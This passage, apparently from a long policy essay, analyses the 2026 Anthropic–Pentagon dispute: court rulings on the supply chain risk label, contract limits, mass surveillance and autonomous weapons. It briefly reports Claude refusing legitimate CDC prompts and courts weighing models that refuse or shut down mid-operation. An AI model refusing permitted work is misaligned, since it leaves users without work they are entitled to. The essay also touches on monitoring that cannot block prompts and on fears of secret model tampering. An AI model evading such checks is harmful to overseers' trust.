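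Yet on the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei, apparently with new contract language attached, to say "I think we are very close here". Judge Lin found this hard to reconcile with the memorandum. A new contract could have removed the risk if it came only from the restrictive terms, which would have given Michael good reason to keep negotiating, but not if it came from Anthropic's ability to tamper with its models. The government's lawyers later argued that the risk did come from tampering, because Anthropic could secretly alter a future model whatever its contract allowed.

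### What Anthropic could see and control

Judge Lin's findings about the technology also bear directly on moral hazard. She found that the limits on Pentagon use were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technologically and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. Claude Gov included a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the monitor could not block anything.

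Once the Pentagon installs a Claude model, the model stays the same, and Anthropic cannot access it, change it or shut it down. To provide an improved version, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government ultimately did not dispute any of this, and it conceded that Claude is no riskier in itself than other opaque AI models.

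The contract the Pentagon refused to sign is the restricted but unenforceable one in the example with made-up numbers. A buyer that means to break the restrictions has good reason to sign such a contract, so the refusal is some evidence that the Pentagon took contract terms seriously. It may have expected its lawyers to insist on compliance, or feared that a leak would expose a breach. It may also have rejected the restrictions on principle, whatever their practical effect. The refusal does not prove that it planned either of the forbidden uses.

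The same findings mean that Anthropic accepted a large commercial risk to hold the Pentagon to promises without being able to check whether officials kept them. Those promises still had some value if Pentagon officials generally honour their contracts, but they gave little protection against officials who do not.

The Pentagon had a stronger argument about what Anthropic builds into a model before delivery. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, found that Claude refused some of its prompts, and the government's lawyers cited this repeatedly. The CDC was using the commercial model, and Judge Lin saw no sign of malice, negligence, or dissatisfaction with how Anthropic resolved the problem. Still, a commander who suspects no malice may worry about a model that refuses a legitimate task.

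### Judge Lin's ruling

Anthropic sued in San Francisco on 9 March. Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. Her ruling covers Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation under § 3252.

Her central finding is that the government punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids. A company that claims retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. If it does, the government must show that it would have done the same without the speech.

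Much of the evidence came from the officials' own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael had written that the company's risk level rose as it became more hostile in the press. The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the term without speaking publicly. Judge Lin was not persuaded, because the restrictions had been in force for two years while officials praised Claude and granted security clearances, and nobody had called Anthropic a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

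The breadth of the measures is stronger evidence of retaliation than their timing. They came the day after Amodei's statement of 26 February, which was both a public criticism and a final refusal, so they could have been a response to either. But if the Pentagon feared a tampered model, it had no need to stop the Treasury from using Claude, or to keep a contractor from using it for work unrelated to the military.

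In April, officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model the company was offering for defensive cybersecurity. According to press reports cited in the ruling, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it. Judge Lin thought it implausible that the government would seek such work from a company it believed to be a saboteur.

She also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure. It had damaged the company's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work without first giving its reasons or letting the company respond. A response might well have mattered, because Anthropic could have explained that it had no way to shut off a deployed model. The government could not point to an emergency that justified acting before hearing from the company.

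The designation also failed under § 3252 itself. That law covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it or "otherwise subvert" it. Judge Lin read this as aimed at covert acts, and held that a supplier does not become an adversary by asking questions or openly insisting on contract terms. The Pentagon had also skipped steps that the law and its own regulations required. Hegseth never explained to Congress why milder measures would not work. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract.

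The order that contractors cut all ties with Anthropic was the easiest part of the case to decide, because the government conceded that no statute authorised it. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. It also lost one statutory claim against five agencies that had taken no final action, but won its constitutional claims against them. It lost every claim against a few agencies that had played no part in the ban.

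Judge Lin permanently blocked the measures but did not order anyone to buy Claude. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier and end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Anthropic challenged the second designation in another court on the same day. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company excluded under the 2018 law can petition the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the notice.

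That court was less receptive from the start. On 8 April a three-judge panel refused to suspend the designation while the case was pending. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains vital AI technology during an active military conflict.

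At the hearing on 19 May, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested that, even leaving aside the officials' rhetoric and the fear of a kill switch, the Pentagon would still worry about an unpredictable model. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, suggested that the main issue was trust and spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines". This is the hold-up problem from the earlier example, in which a provider narrows its use policy after the buyer has come to depend on the provider.

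The panel ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They held that the Pentagon had "ample support" (quoted in Bot Mutiny) for concluding that Claude's continued use in its systems was a security risk covered by the 2018 law. They also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims.

The majority held that a supplier's good motive is irrelevant. This is quite reasonable from the point of view of a soldier whose software fails, because a model that stops working for ethical reasons does as much damage as one that an enemy has sabotaged. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" (quoted in Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

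The majority also responded to the finding that Anthropic cannot change a deployed model. It reasoned that Anthropic trains each new version and can therefore shape how the Pentagon's system will behave. This is compatible with Judge Lin's findings about the technology, and the two courts differ mainly over its implications. She stressed that the Pentagon tests every new version and decides when to install it, and that the government had offered no evidence that these tests were inadequate. The majority was willing to let the Pentagon judge how much risk remained. Tests can miss a behaviour that nobody thought to look for, though that is true of every supplier's models.

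The reasoning about new versions is therefore too broad to distinguish Anthropic from other suppliers. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority relied on Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute, which both distinguish the company. But an honest supplier discloses these signs of risk voluntarily. A supplier with the same objections could sign the unrestricted-use term without disclosing them and train its models to refuse certain tasks. It would look safer than Anthropic, but the Pentagon would have less warning of a refusal.

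Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson made a related point in her dissent, arguing that a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not a risk that justifies exclusion under the 2018 law. On her reading, the Pentagon may buy elsewhere if it dislikes a supplier's terms, but open disagreement about those terms does not make the supplier a supply chain risk.

Outside commentators were similarly divided. *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026), a post on a conservative legal blog, welcomed the ruling, arguing that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. This is a good reason to stop buying Claude, and neither court denied the Pentagon that choice. But the Pentagon wanted more, because it also receives Claude inside other companies' products, and ending its own contract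 with Anthropic would not remove those copies. Judge Lin had replied that ordinary procurement rules can also deal with subcontractors, and that Michael's memorandum did not mention the problem.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, supported Anthropic in court. Its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the decision widens the range of conduct that can count as a supply chain risk and leaves other contractors unsure whether their own conduct counts. CCIA's members have an obvious interest in a narrow reading of the law, but the uncertainty is real. Many suppliers restrict how customers use their products, and the ruling gives them little guidance about which restrictions are risky to insist on.

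### How both results can stand

The two courts reviewed different government actions under different laws.

| | Judge Lin, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the § 3252 designation | The designation under the 2018 law |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
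| Supplier's motive | An open refusal in good faith is not subversion | Irrelevant |
| Free speech | Unlawful retaliation | No violation |
| Due process | The government had to give notice first | No violation |
| Outcome | Measures blocked | Exclusion upheld |

Much of the disagreement comes from the wording of the two statutes. The older law refers to an "adversary" who may "subvert" a system, which suggests an enemy, and Judge Lin could point out that the Pentagon's instructions under that law mentioned foreign intelligence services and terrorists. The newer law is broader, because "any person" includes a friendly supplier and "manipulate" can describe an open change as well as a secret one. Henderson's dissent shows that this broader wording does not require the majority's result, because Congress listed manipulation beside sabotage and malicious functions. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic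 Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own statements indicate that it had other threats in mind.

Under the 2018 law, an agency must normally notify a supplier and let it respond before excluding it, but the head of the agency can act first if national security urgently requires it. The D.C. Circuit accepted Hegseth's use of this exception, while Judge Lin, who was considering the Constitution and the other statute, found no urgency.

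The wording of the two laws cannot fully explain why the courts ruled differently, because both courts also considered whether the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, and the same First Amendment applies in both. They differed partly because Judge Lin was reviewing the whole campaign, including the ban covering civilian agencies and the contractor boycott, which are hard to explain on security grounds. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain. It also deferred more to Hegseth, holding that it was his responsibility to balance the risks of a new technology.

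Neither court has authority over the other. The government appealed Judge Lin's March preliminary order to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states. Both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the Ninth Circuit agrees with her about the Constitution while the D.C. Circuit's decision stands, the Supreme Court will have a stronger reason to hear the dispute.

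Together, the rulings meant that in the autumn of 2026 the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its systems and out of the products that contractors built for it. Those contractors could still use Claude for unrelated work, and civilian agencies no longer had to follow the president's ban.

### The rehearing petition

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, either through the same panel or en banc, with all the court's active judges. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the majority gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, since he can exclude one without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Supreme Court and circuit precedent and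 with Judge Lin's ruling.

Anthropic's most promising argument may be that the decision conflicts with the D.C. Circuit's own precedent. On 18 August, five weeks before the Anthropic decision, the court ruled for Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". It held that the government should have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it reply before applying the label. Judge Lin relied heavily on the Hesai ruling. The Pentagon can answer that the 2018 law expressly exempts urgent cases, although Anthropic would say that its case was not urgent because Michael was still negotiating with the company.

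The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. The prediction deserves some caution, because three cases are few and appeals courts rarely grant such requests. No decision on the petition had become public by early December 2026. The exclusion remained in force because the court had refused in April to suspend it.

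### What remains of the right to refuse

Neither ruling requires Anthropic to accept an unrestricted-use term, or the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic without one. The two courts disagree about what consequences a provider may face for refusing, beyond losing the contract.

The size of that additional cost strongly affects a provider's incentive to refuse. In the earlier example, selling on unrestricted terms earns the provider 5 − 10*s*, where *s* is its share of an expected harm of 10. If the provider earns nothing by refusing, it refuses once *s* exceeds 0.5. If refusing also costs it 5 in business with other customers, *s* has to exceed 1, so even a provider that cared about the whole harm as much as its victims do would have no reason to refuse. A provider would then refuse only if it ruled out the use absolutely or gave the harm more weight than the victims' losses would justify.

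Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the ceiling of its two-year Pentagon agreement. The company had an incentive to give a high figure in a lawsuit, but the government offered no evidence against it. The estimate includes the contractor boycott and the ban on civilian agencies, both of which Judge Lin blocked. The part the D.C. Circuit upheld is narrower and should cost less, though it could still ruin a company that sells mainly to the military.

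A provider might refuse quietly to try to avoid the penalty. If it were penalized anyway, it might still have a First Amendment claim before Judge Lin, who treated Anthropic's private explanations to the Pentagon as protected speech along with its public ones. It would have a harder time proving retaliation without angry public statements from officials. In the D.C. Circuit, staying quiet would help only if the Pentagon had based the penalty on the publicity and not on the restrictions themselves.

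Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether the government can force a provider to supply a model without restrictions. It is also unclear whether an order under the Act could make a company train a new model or only hand over an existing one. An existing model would soon be outdated, and to get a new one the Pentagon would have to rely on engineers who object to the task.

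The courts also had no need to decide whether either forbidden use would be lawful or what exactly "mass surveillance" covers.

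## Who should decide which lawful uses are illegitimate?

Anthropic would probably have objected just as strongly if a court had declared both uses lawful. A government can act lawfully but illegitimately, either because it lacks rightful authority or because the act is wrong in itself. In 1944 the US Supreme Court upheld the wartime exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast, and in 1988 Congress apologised for the policy. Nearly everyone accepts that governments sometimes do lawful things they should not do, but the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about whether a supplier may act on its own view of which lawful acts those are.

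### The buyer's argument

The Pentagon's case comes in scattered statements and orders, which add up to roughly this:

1. Decisions about using force and watching people belong to the public.
2. Elected officials, and the people they supervise, answer to the public for those decisions.
3. A company does not.
4. A supplier's terms should therefore add nothing to the limits already in law.

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, makes commanders and agency heads responsible for keeping military AI within the law. The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), traces military authority from voters to the president they elect, and then down to the soldier.

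Some people who disliked the Pentagon's methods accept this principle. *Anthropic and the Department of War* (2026), a post on the blog thezvi, quotes Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration. In Ball's summary, the Pentagon's view was that only the Constitution and US law should constrain how the military uses technology. He thought this made sense, and said that a private company regulating the military's use of AI "doesn't sound quite right".

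The first three steps are hard to deny. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary or cut the budget. Nobody elected Dario Amodei, who answers to Anthropic's board, investors and customers. If soldiers die because a model refused a task, the public will mostly blame the officials who sent them. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump accused Anthropic in February of endangering troops.

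However, accountability is weaker in practice than in the argument. The June order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so someone an agency wrongly watches cannot sue for a breach of the order.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that a limit in a contract takes the decision away from officials. But accountable Pentagon officials chose to accept Anthropic's restrictions in 2025. Ball concedes that the government enters into contracts like anyone else.

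The buyer's best reply is that consent means little without an alternative. According to Ball, Anthropic was then the only AI company whose models worked on classified networks, and researchers at rival labs held similar, often stricter, principles. If every leading provider excluded the same use, the country would lose a lawful option without a vote.

### The provider's argument

Anthropic's side can be put in the same form:

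1. The law lags behind what AI makes possible.
2. Some acts that are lawful one at a time become something different at scale.
3. Nobody is obliged to supply what they hold to be gravely wrong.
4. A supplier may therefore exclude such uses from the sale.

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, argues that where mass domestic surveillance is legal, this is only because the law has not caught up with AI. That may be so, but a gap in the law can have different causes. A supplier that excludes a use legislators have never considered overrides no public decision, whereas one that excludes a use they debated and declined to ban is substituting its judgement for theirs. Surveillance with purchased data falls somewhere in between. Amodei points to bipartisan opposition in Congress, but that opposition has not yet prevailed.

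Scott Alexander defends the appeal to conscience in *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* (Astral Codex Ten). He argues that a company's duties to its country are those in the country's laws and Constitution, which include freedom of contract and of conscience, and that it has no further duty to take part in what it believes is an assault on citizens' freedoms. If the government finds a law that compels Anthropic to help, he thinks the company should either obey or disobey openly and accept the punishment.

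The engineers who would have to build the system have consciences, so the argument does not require the company to have one. Whether a company can have a conscience is debatable, since its shareholders may just want the revenue and its staff may disagree with one another.

US law excuses conscientious objectors from military service only if they object to all war, and Anthropic plainly does not. But a company needs much less justification to turn down a sale than a drafted soldier needs to refuse service, because the soldier is asking to be let off a legal duty that falls on others and the company had no duty to sell. This would change if the government used the Defense Production Act to impose one.

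Taken literally, the two conclusions allow the provider to exclude a use and the buyer to refuse to buy on those terms. Ball, who shares the Pentagon's concern about private control, and Alexander, who supports Anthropic, both thought the Pentagon should cancel the contract and find another supplier if it could not agree with Anthropic. The arguments conflict only when the buyer cannot do without this supplier, or claims a right to punish the supplier for its terms.

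### Profiles from purchased data

Suppose the agency from the earlier example buys location, browsing and shopping records from data brokers, and a model combines them into profiles of ten million people.

US law appears to permit much AI-assisted mass surveillance. According to Amodei, the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, says it is perfectly legal for authorities to acquire such data in bulk and analyse it with AI, even if the result amounts to mass surveillance.

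The main constitutional limit is the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company. But the police in that case had compelled the company to hand over the records. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not read the ruling as requiring a warrant for data it buys. Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, wrote during the dispute that mass surveillance violates the Fourth Amendment (quoted on thezvi). Courts may eventually agree with him about profiles like these, but an agency with an unrestricted-use term does not have to wait for a ruling.

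The labour needed to compile profiles of people illustrates the claim that scale changes an act. If an analyst needs a day to compile one profile, ten million profiles would take 40,000 analysts a year. No agency would attempt that, so legislators had little reason to forbid it. If a model can compile each profile for a dollar, the whole job costs $10 million. The high cost of compiling profiles had protected people's privacy, and no law replaced that protection when the cost fell.

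The Supreme Court accepted a version of this reasoning in *Carpenter*, where it held that a long record of someone's movements reveals far more than any single sighting. The decision supports Anthropic's premise, but it also gives the Pentagon a reply, because it shows that courts can adapt old law to new technology without a supplier's help, even if slowly.

Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon said publicly it had no intention of conducting mass surveillance. Yet according to the Internet Governance Project, the Pentagon refused Anthropic's request for a clause against the bulk collection of Americans' publicly available information. This suggests that the real disagreement was about lawfully acquired data, but it does not show that anyone planned to profile the population. Such a clause could also stop analysts from collecting public posts in bulk to trace a foreign propaganda campaign,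 a use few people would call illegitimate.

Officials can also reasonably ask why a shoe company may hold a profile that a counterterrorism agency may not hold. The usual answer is that the agency, unlike the company, can arrest people.

The June order forbids the use of AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". This does not cover the surveillance in dispute, which is both authorised and lawful. The privacy group EPIC writes in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the order pays lip service to constitutional rights and privacy law.

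### What Directive 3000.09 requires of autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, is less restrictive than often assumed. Many people believe the Pentagon's rules already forbid the weapons Anthropic objected to. The thezvi post, for example, treats a breach of Anthropic's limit as already illegal under the directive.

It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, although software may find, track and rank possible targets.

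The directive requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever a weapon uses force. It does not require a person to approve each strike, and the Arms Control Association points out that the 2023 text does not define the quoted phrase. Some vagueness is probably unavoidable, because a ship's crew under attack from twenty missiles cannot approve every shot, while officers planning an airstrike on a building usually have time to check.

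The other requirements are more concrete. The Pentagon must test a weapon under realistic conditions, including against enemies who adapt to it. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get more instructions. Trained operators need clear procedures for switching its functions on and off, and lawyers must review whether it complies with the law of war.

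Most new autonomous weapons also need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before entering service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve development, and the under secretary for acquisition must also approve entry into service. A substantial change to a weapon's algorithms can require both approvals again. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic, was the under secretary for research and engineering in 2026, so he would have been one of the officials deciding whether to develop the weapons that Anthropic wanted to exclude.

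The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review. It also exempts supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles by firing at equipment, and systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need, and the directive does not apply to cyber weapons.

Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, told reporters in 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2023). The policy also binds only the Pentagon. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic notes that the policy does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones, and that the United States has no government-wide policy on such weapons.

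If officials completed the reviews, the Pentagon could field the kind of weapon that Anthropic excluded. It can also rewrite the rules, because the directive is internal policy and not a statute, as Rosen stresses in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*. The June order gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive, a deadline that NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put at early September. The Pentagon had apparently published no new version by early December.

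Shanahan, a veteran of Pentagon policy debates, told Breaking Defense that 90 days was enough for modest changes but that a sweeping overhaul would be hard to do properly that quickly. In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the new text would prevent autonomous weapons from firing on American troops, and warned that foreign adversaries might manipulate systems the military had fielded hastily. A provider that accepts an unrestricted-use term under the 2023 text also accepts whatever text replaces it.

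### Where the weapons limit falls

The meaning of "fully autonomous weapons" is also disputed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The Internet Governance Project writes that fully autonomous weapons do not yet exist, but by the directive's definition they do, since some naval guns can already detect and shoot down incoming missiles automatically.

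Amodei describes them as weapons that take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets. Taken literally, that description might also cover the naval gun. Yet Small Wars Journal's *Selective Virtue* (2026), an essay by the retired army officer Scott Rutter, reports that Anthropic had agreed in December 2025 to let the Pentagon use its models for missile defence. A workable clause would have had to separate the two uses more carefully, so a buyer could fairly be nervous about a short prohibition.

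Anthropic's limit may also miss the use that matters most in practice. Rosen points out that AI systems already help generate targets in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran, although they fall below the threshold of lethal autonomy. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. An officer who approves a suggested target every thirty seconds is formally in control, but the Internet Governance Project warns that people who work with such systems tend to defer to them. It cites police forces that arrested the wrong people after relying too heavily on facial recognition. A rule that forbids full autonomy but allows such approvals is easy to state, but it may not prevent many wrongful deaths.

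### Reliability and rights

Amodei objects to autonomous weapons mainly because he considers today's models too unreliable to run them. He accepts that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense." By his account, Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability, but the Pentagon did not accept.

Better models could eventually reverse this objection. Suppose that soldiers misidentify one target in a hundred and a model misidentifies one in fifty. Keeping the soldiers in charge saves lives, but if the model improves to one in five hundred, keeping them in charge leads to more deaths, at least by this measure. Some evidence on effectiveness also supports the Pentagon. The Internet Governance Project reports that AI-enabled strike systems in Ukraine hit targets at three to four times the usual rate, with fewer human losses.

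Whether a weapon is reliable is largely an empirical question, so the provider and the Pentagon could in principle agree on a test and let the prohibition lapse once a weapon passes it. A permanent veto by the provider is therefore hard to justify on reliability grounds alone.

Part of the objection would remain even if such weapons tested as perfectly reliable, because they would still carry out illegal orders. Amodei also argues that they cannot be relied on to exercise the judgement of professional troops, and according to the thezvi post, he hopes that a human would refuse or report an illegal order.

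The objection to mass surveillance is of this kind from the start. More accurate models would lead officials to suspect the wrong person less often, but they would also give the government a more complete picture of everyone else, including its critics. Engineering can't settle how much of that power a government should have, so the provider's expertise counts for much less here than it does on weapons.

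### Executives and defence policy

Rutter warns that a company's board and its founder's conscience become "the de facto rule-setter" for some of the most consequential technology in history. Even people who approve of the founder's conscience can reasonably worry about this. But a refusal sets national policy only if no other company will sell. Rutter himself observes that OpenAI completed its Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's exit and that the government's requirements "migrate" to the next vendor. If that is right, Anthropic's executives were setting policy only for their own company.

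The complaint is more serious when there are fewer capable providers, or when they all adopt the same exclusions. Even then, Congress could pass a law requiring the company to supply the capability, and the company would have to obey or face the consequences. A supplier's refusal is therefore weaker than a constitutional veto.

Other providers might use the same power of refusal for worse ends. One could bar customers from using its product to help an ally because it sells to the ally's enemy. Another might stop serving an elected government because its owner supports the other party. Anyone who defends Anthropic's right to refuse has to address these cases.

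One answer is to respect only exclusions that are narrow, public and fixed before the sale. This prevents a provider from opportunistically imposing new exclusions during a war, though it could still announce a bad exclusion openly and in advance. The government could then protect itself by buying elsewhere.

Buyers also change. If officials sign an unrestricted-use term today, every later administration inherits it, including ones those officials would not trust with it. Ball sympathizes with the Pentagon's principle, but he wrote that if the executive branch could use near-future AI without restriction, the United States would "functionally cease to be a republic". Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, agreed with him. It's unclear whether this risk is worse than the risk of a state losing a tool it needs. The state can usually get another tool, unless it loses the first in the middle of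 a war, while a government that uses AI to entrench itself may be very hard to remove.

### Lawful according to whom?

First Amendment Watch describes Hegseth's demand as covering any use that the Pentagon deemed lawful. The word "deemed" matters because government lawyers often interpret the law in secret. From 2006 the National Security Agency collected Americans' phone records in bulk under a reading of the Patriot Act that a secret court had approved. The public learned of the programme from Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, and a federal appeals court held in 2015 that the Act had not authorised it.

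For nine years, officials could in good faith have called this programme a lawful use. A provider whose contract allowed unrestricted use would have had no contractual ground to object.

A defender of the Pentagon can argue that public institutions handled the problem. Judges and congressional committees oversaw the programme, and Congress corrected the mistake by ending it in 2015, without any supplier having to overrule anyone. This is true, but Congress acted only after someone had leaked the secret.

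Secrecy affects weapons policy too. After the 2023 update to Directive 3000.09, Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The military has good reasons not to tell an enemy which weapons are coming, but this secrecy also makes it difficult for voters to hold anyone to account for them, and the buyer's argument relies on voters being able to do so.

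Alexander writes that Anthropic could ideally wait for an illegal request and then challenge it in court, but the request would probably be so highly classified that the company could not even mention it. He concedes that a contractual ban would run into the same problem, because it is hard to sue over classified conduct. A ban is therefore a poor substitute for public oversight. Its main effect is probably inside the buyer's organisation, where a lawyer who dislikes a proposal can point to a clause that forbids it.

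### Refusing a sale and controlling a tool

The June order directs national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or secretly modify an AI system that troops depend on. The buyer's most persuasive argument is that losing a tool during an operation may get soldiers killed, whereas a commander who never had it would have planned without it. Similarly, a surgeon may decline to operate but may not leave partway through.

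Anthropic's restrictions were mostly on the permissible side of this line. They were terms of sale, and Judge Lin found that the company could not switch off a deployed model. Amodei also promised to keep the models available during any move to another supplier. The approval role that Michael described comes much closer to control, as does a provider's right to narrow its use policy mid-contract.

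Under the same order, agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the order's policies, though they may grant exceptions of up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations, introducing an assessment by its fellows Nguyen and Horowitz, takes this to mean companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology. If that is right, the government would treat a supplier that rules out certain uses before the sale much like one that interferes afterwards, even though almost all the danger to troops comes from interference.

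### Are Anthropic's limits selective?

Rutter also complains that Anthropic picks its principles to suit itself, and he calls drawing the line at autonomous targeting and domestic spying "risk management dressed as moral philosophy". Amodei has predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment as high as 20 per cent, yet Anthropic keeps building it. Claude was also used to support the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, which struck more than 1,700 targets in its first 72 hours.

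Inconsistency is evidence about Anthropic's motives, but it is weak evidence about whether mass surveillance is wrong. Rutter himself calls the company's concerns legitimate. Supporting a war while objecting to particular methods is also an ordinary moral position, and the law of war is based on it. His criticism is a stronger objection to the idea that the public should trust Anthropic's judgement in general, but the provider's argument does not require that trust. Rutter also claims that Amodei does not call for government rules on military AI, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's January essay and his complaint that the law has fallen behind.

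Rosen raises a harder case of selectivity. Neither Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon nor OpenAI's prohibits mass surveillance of foreigners. If Anthropic objects to surveillance because everyone has a right to privacy, it is difficult to see why that right should exclude foreigners. Amodei's wording suggests a different reason, that domestic surveillance is "incompatible with democratic values". A government that watches its own voters can intimidate the people who are supposed to control it, and spying abroad does not threaten elections at home in the same way. This reasoning is coherent, but it gives people in other countries no protection.

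Several organisations judged the Pentagon more harshly than the company. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treats the rejection of Anthropic's limits as a clear sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. That goes a little too far, since a department can reject a supplier's limits on principle and still keep safeguards of its own. *The Cost of Conscience* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, warned before the ban that cutting off a company for principled limits would teach the industry that "responsibility is a liability". This argument is stronger because it depends only on what other providers see happen to Anthropic.

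### Asking Congress to decide

Many participants would prefer that neither the Pentagon nor a company made the final decision. Rosen argues that contracts cannot replace public rules for military AI, and notes that OpenAI negotiated its own safeguards privately, without congressional oversight. The legal scholar Rozenshtein thinks Congress should write the rules, according to the thezvi post's summary of his view. Rutter wants an independent panel of industry, military and civil society representatives to set binding standards. A Senate panel has since approved rules on autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

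A statute would address much of each side's complaint. It would have the democratic authority that Anthropic's use policy lacks, and the Pentagon could not rewrite it alone, as it can rewrite Directive 3000.09. A provider could still refuse, on grounds of conscience, to supply its model for a use that Congress had expressly approved, but it could no longer justify the refusal by saying that the law was out of date.

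The Internet Governance Project also wants clearer laws, but it would give companies a larger role in governing AI, arguing that they understand their own systems best and are often the first to notice the risks. This is a good reason for officials to listen when Anthropic warns that its model is too unreliable to fire a weapon. It is a much weaker reason to let Anthropic decide how much privacy citizens should give up for security, because knowing how a model works does not help much with that question.

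## Is a provider morally responsible for what its buyers do?

Suppose the agency does search the whole population's records, and the search is a grave wrong. The official who ordered it and the staff who carried it out bear most of the blame. The provider shares the blame if it is complicit, meaning that it is responsible for contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. If the agency is right that the search is justified, the provider is not complicit, because there is no wrong to contribute to.

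The argument against the provider is that anyone who knowingly makes a substantial contribution to a grave wrong shares responsibility for it. A provider can make a substantial contribution, because without a model the search would take tens of thousands of analysts. The provider can also know what its customer is going to do, at least if the customer says so.

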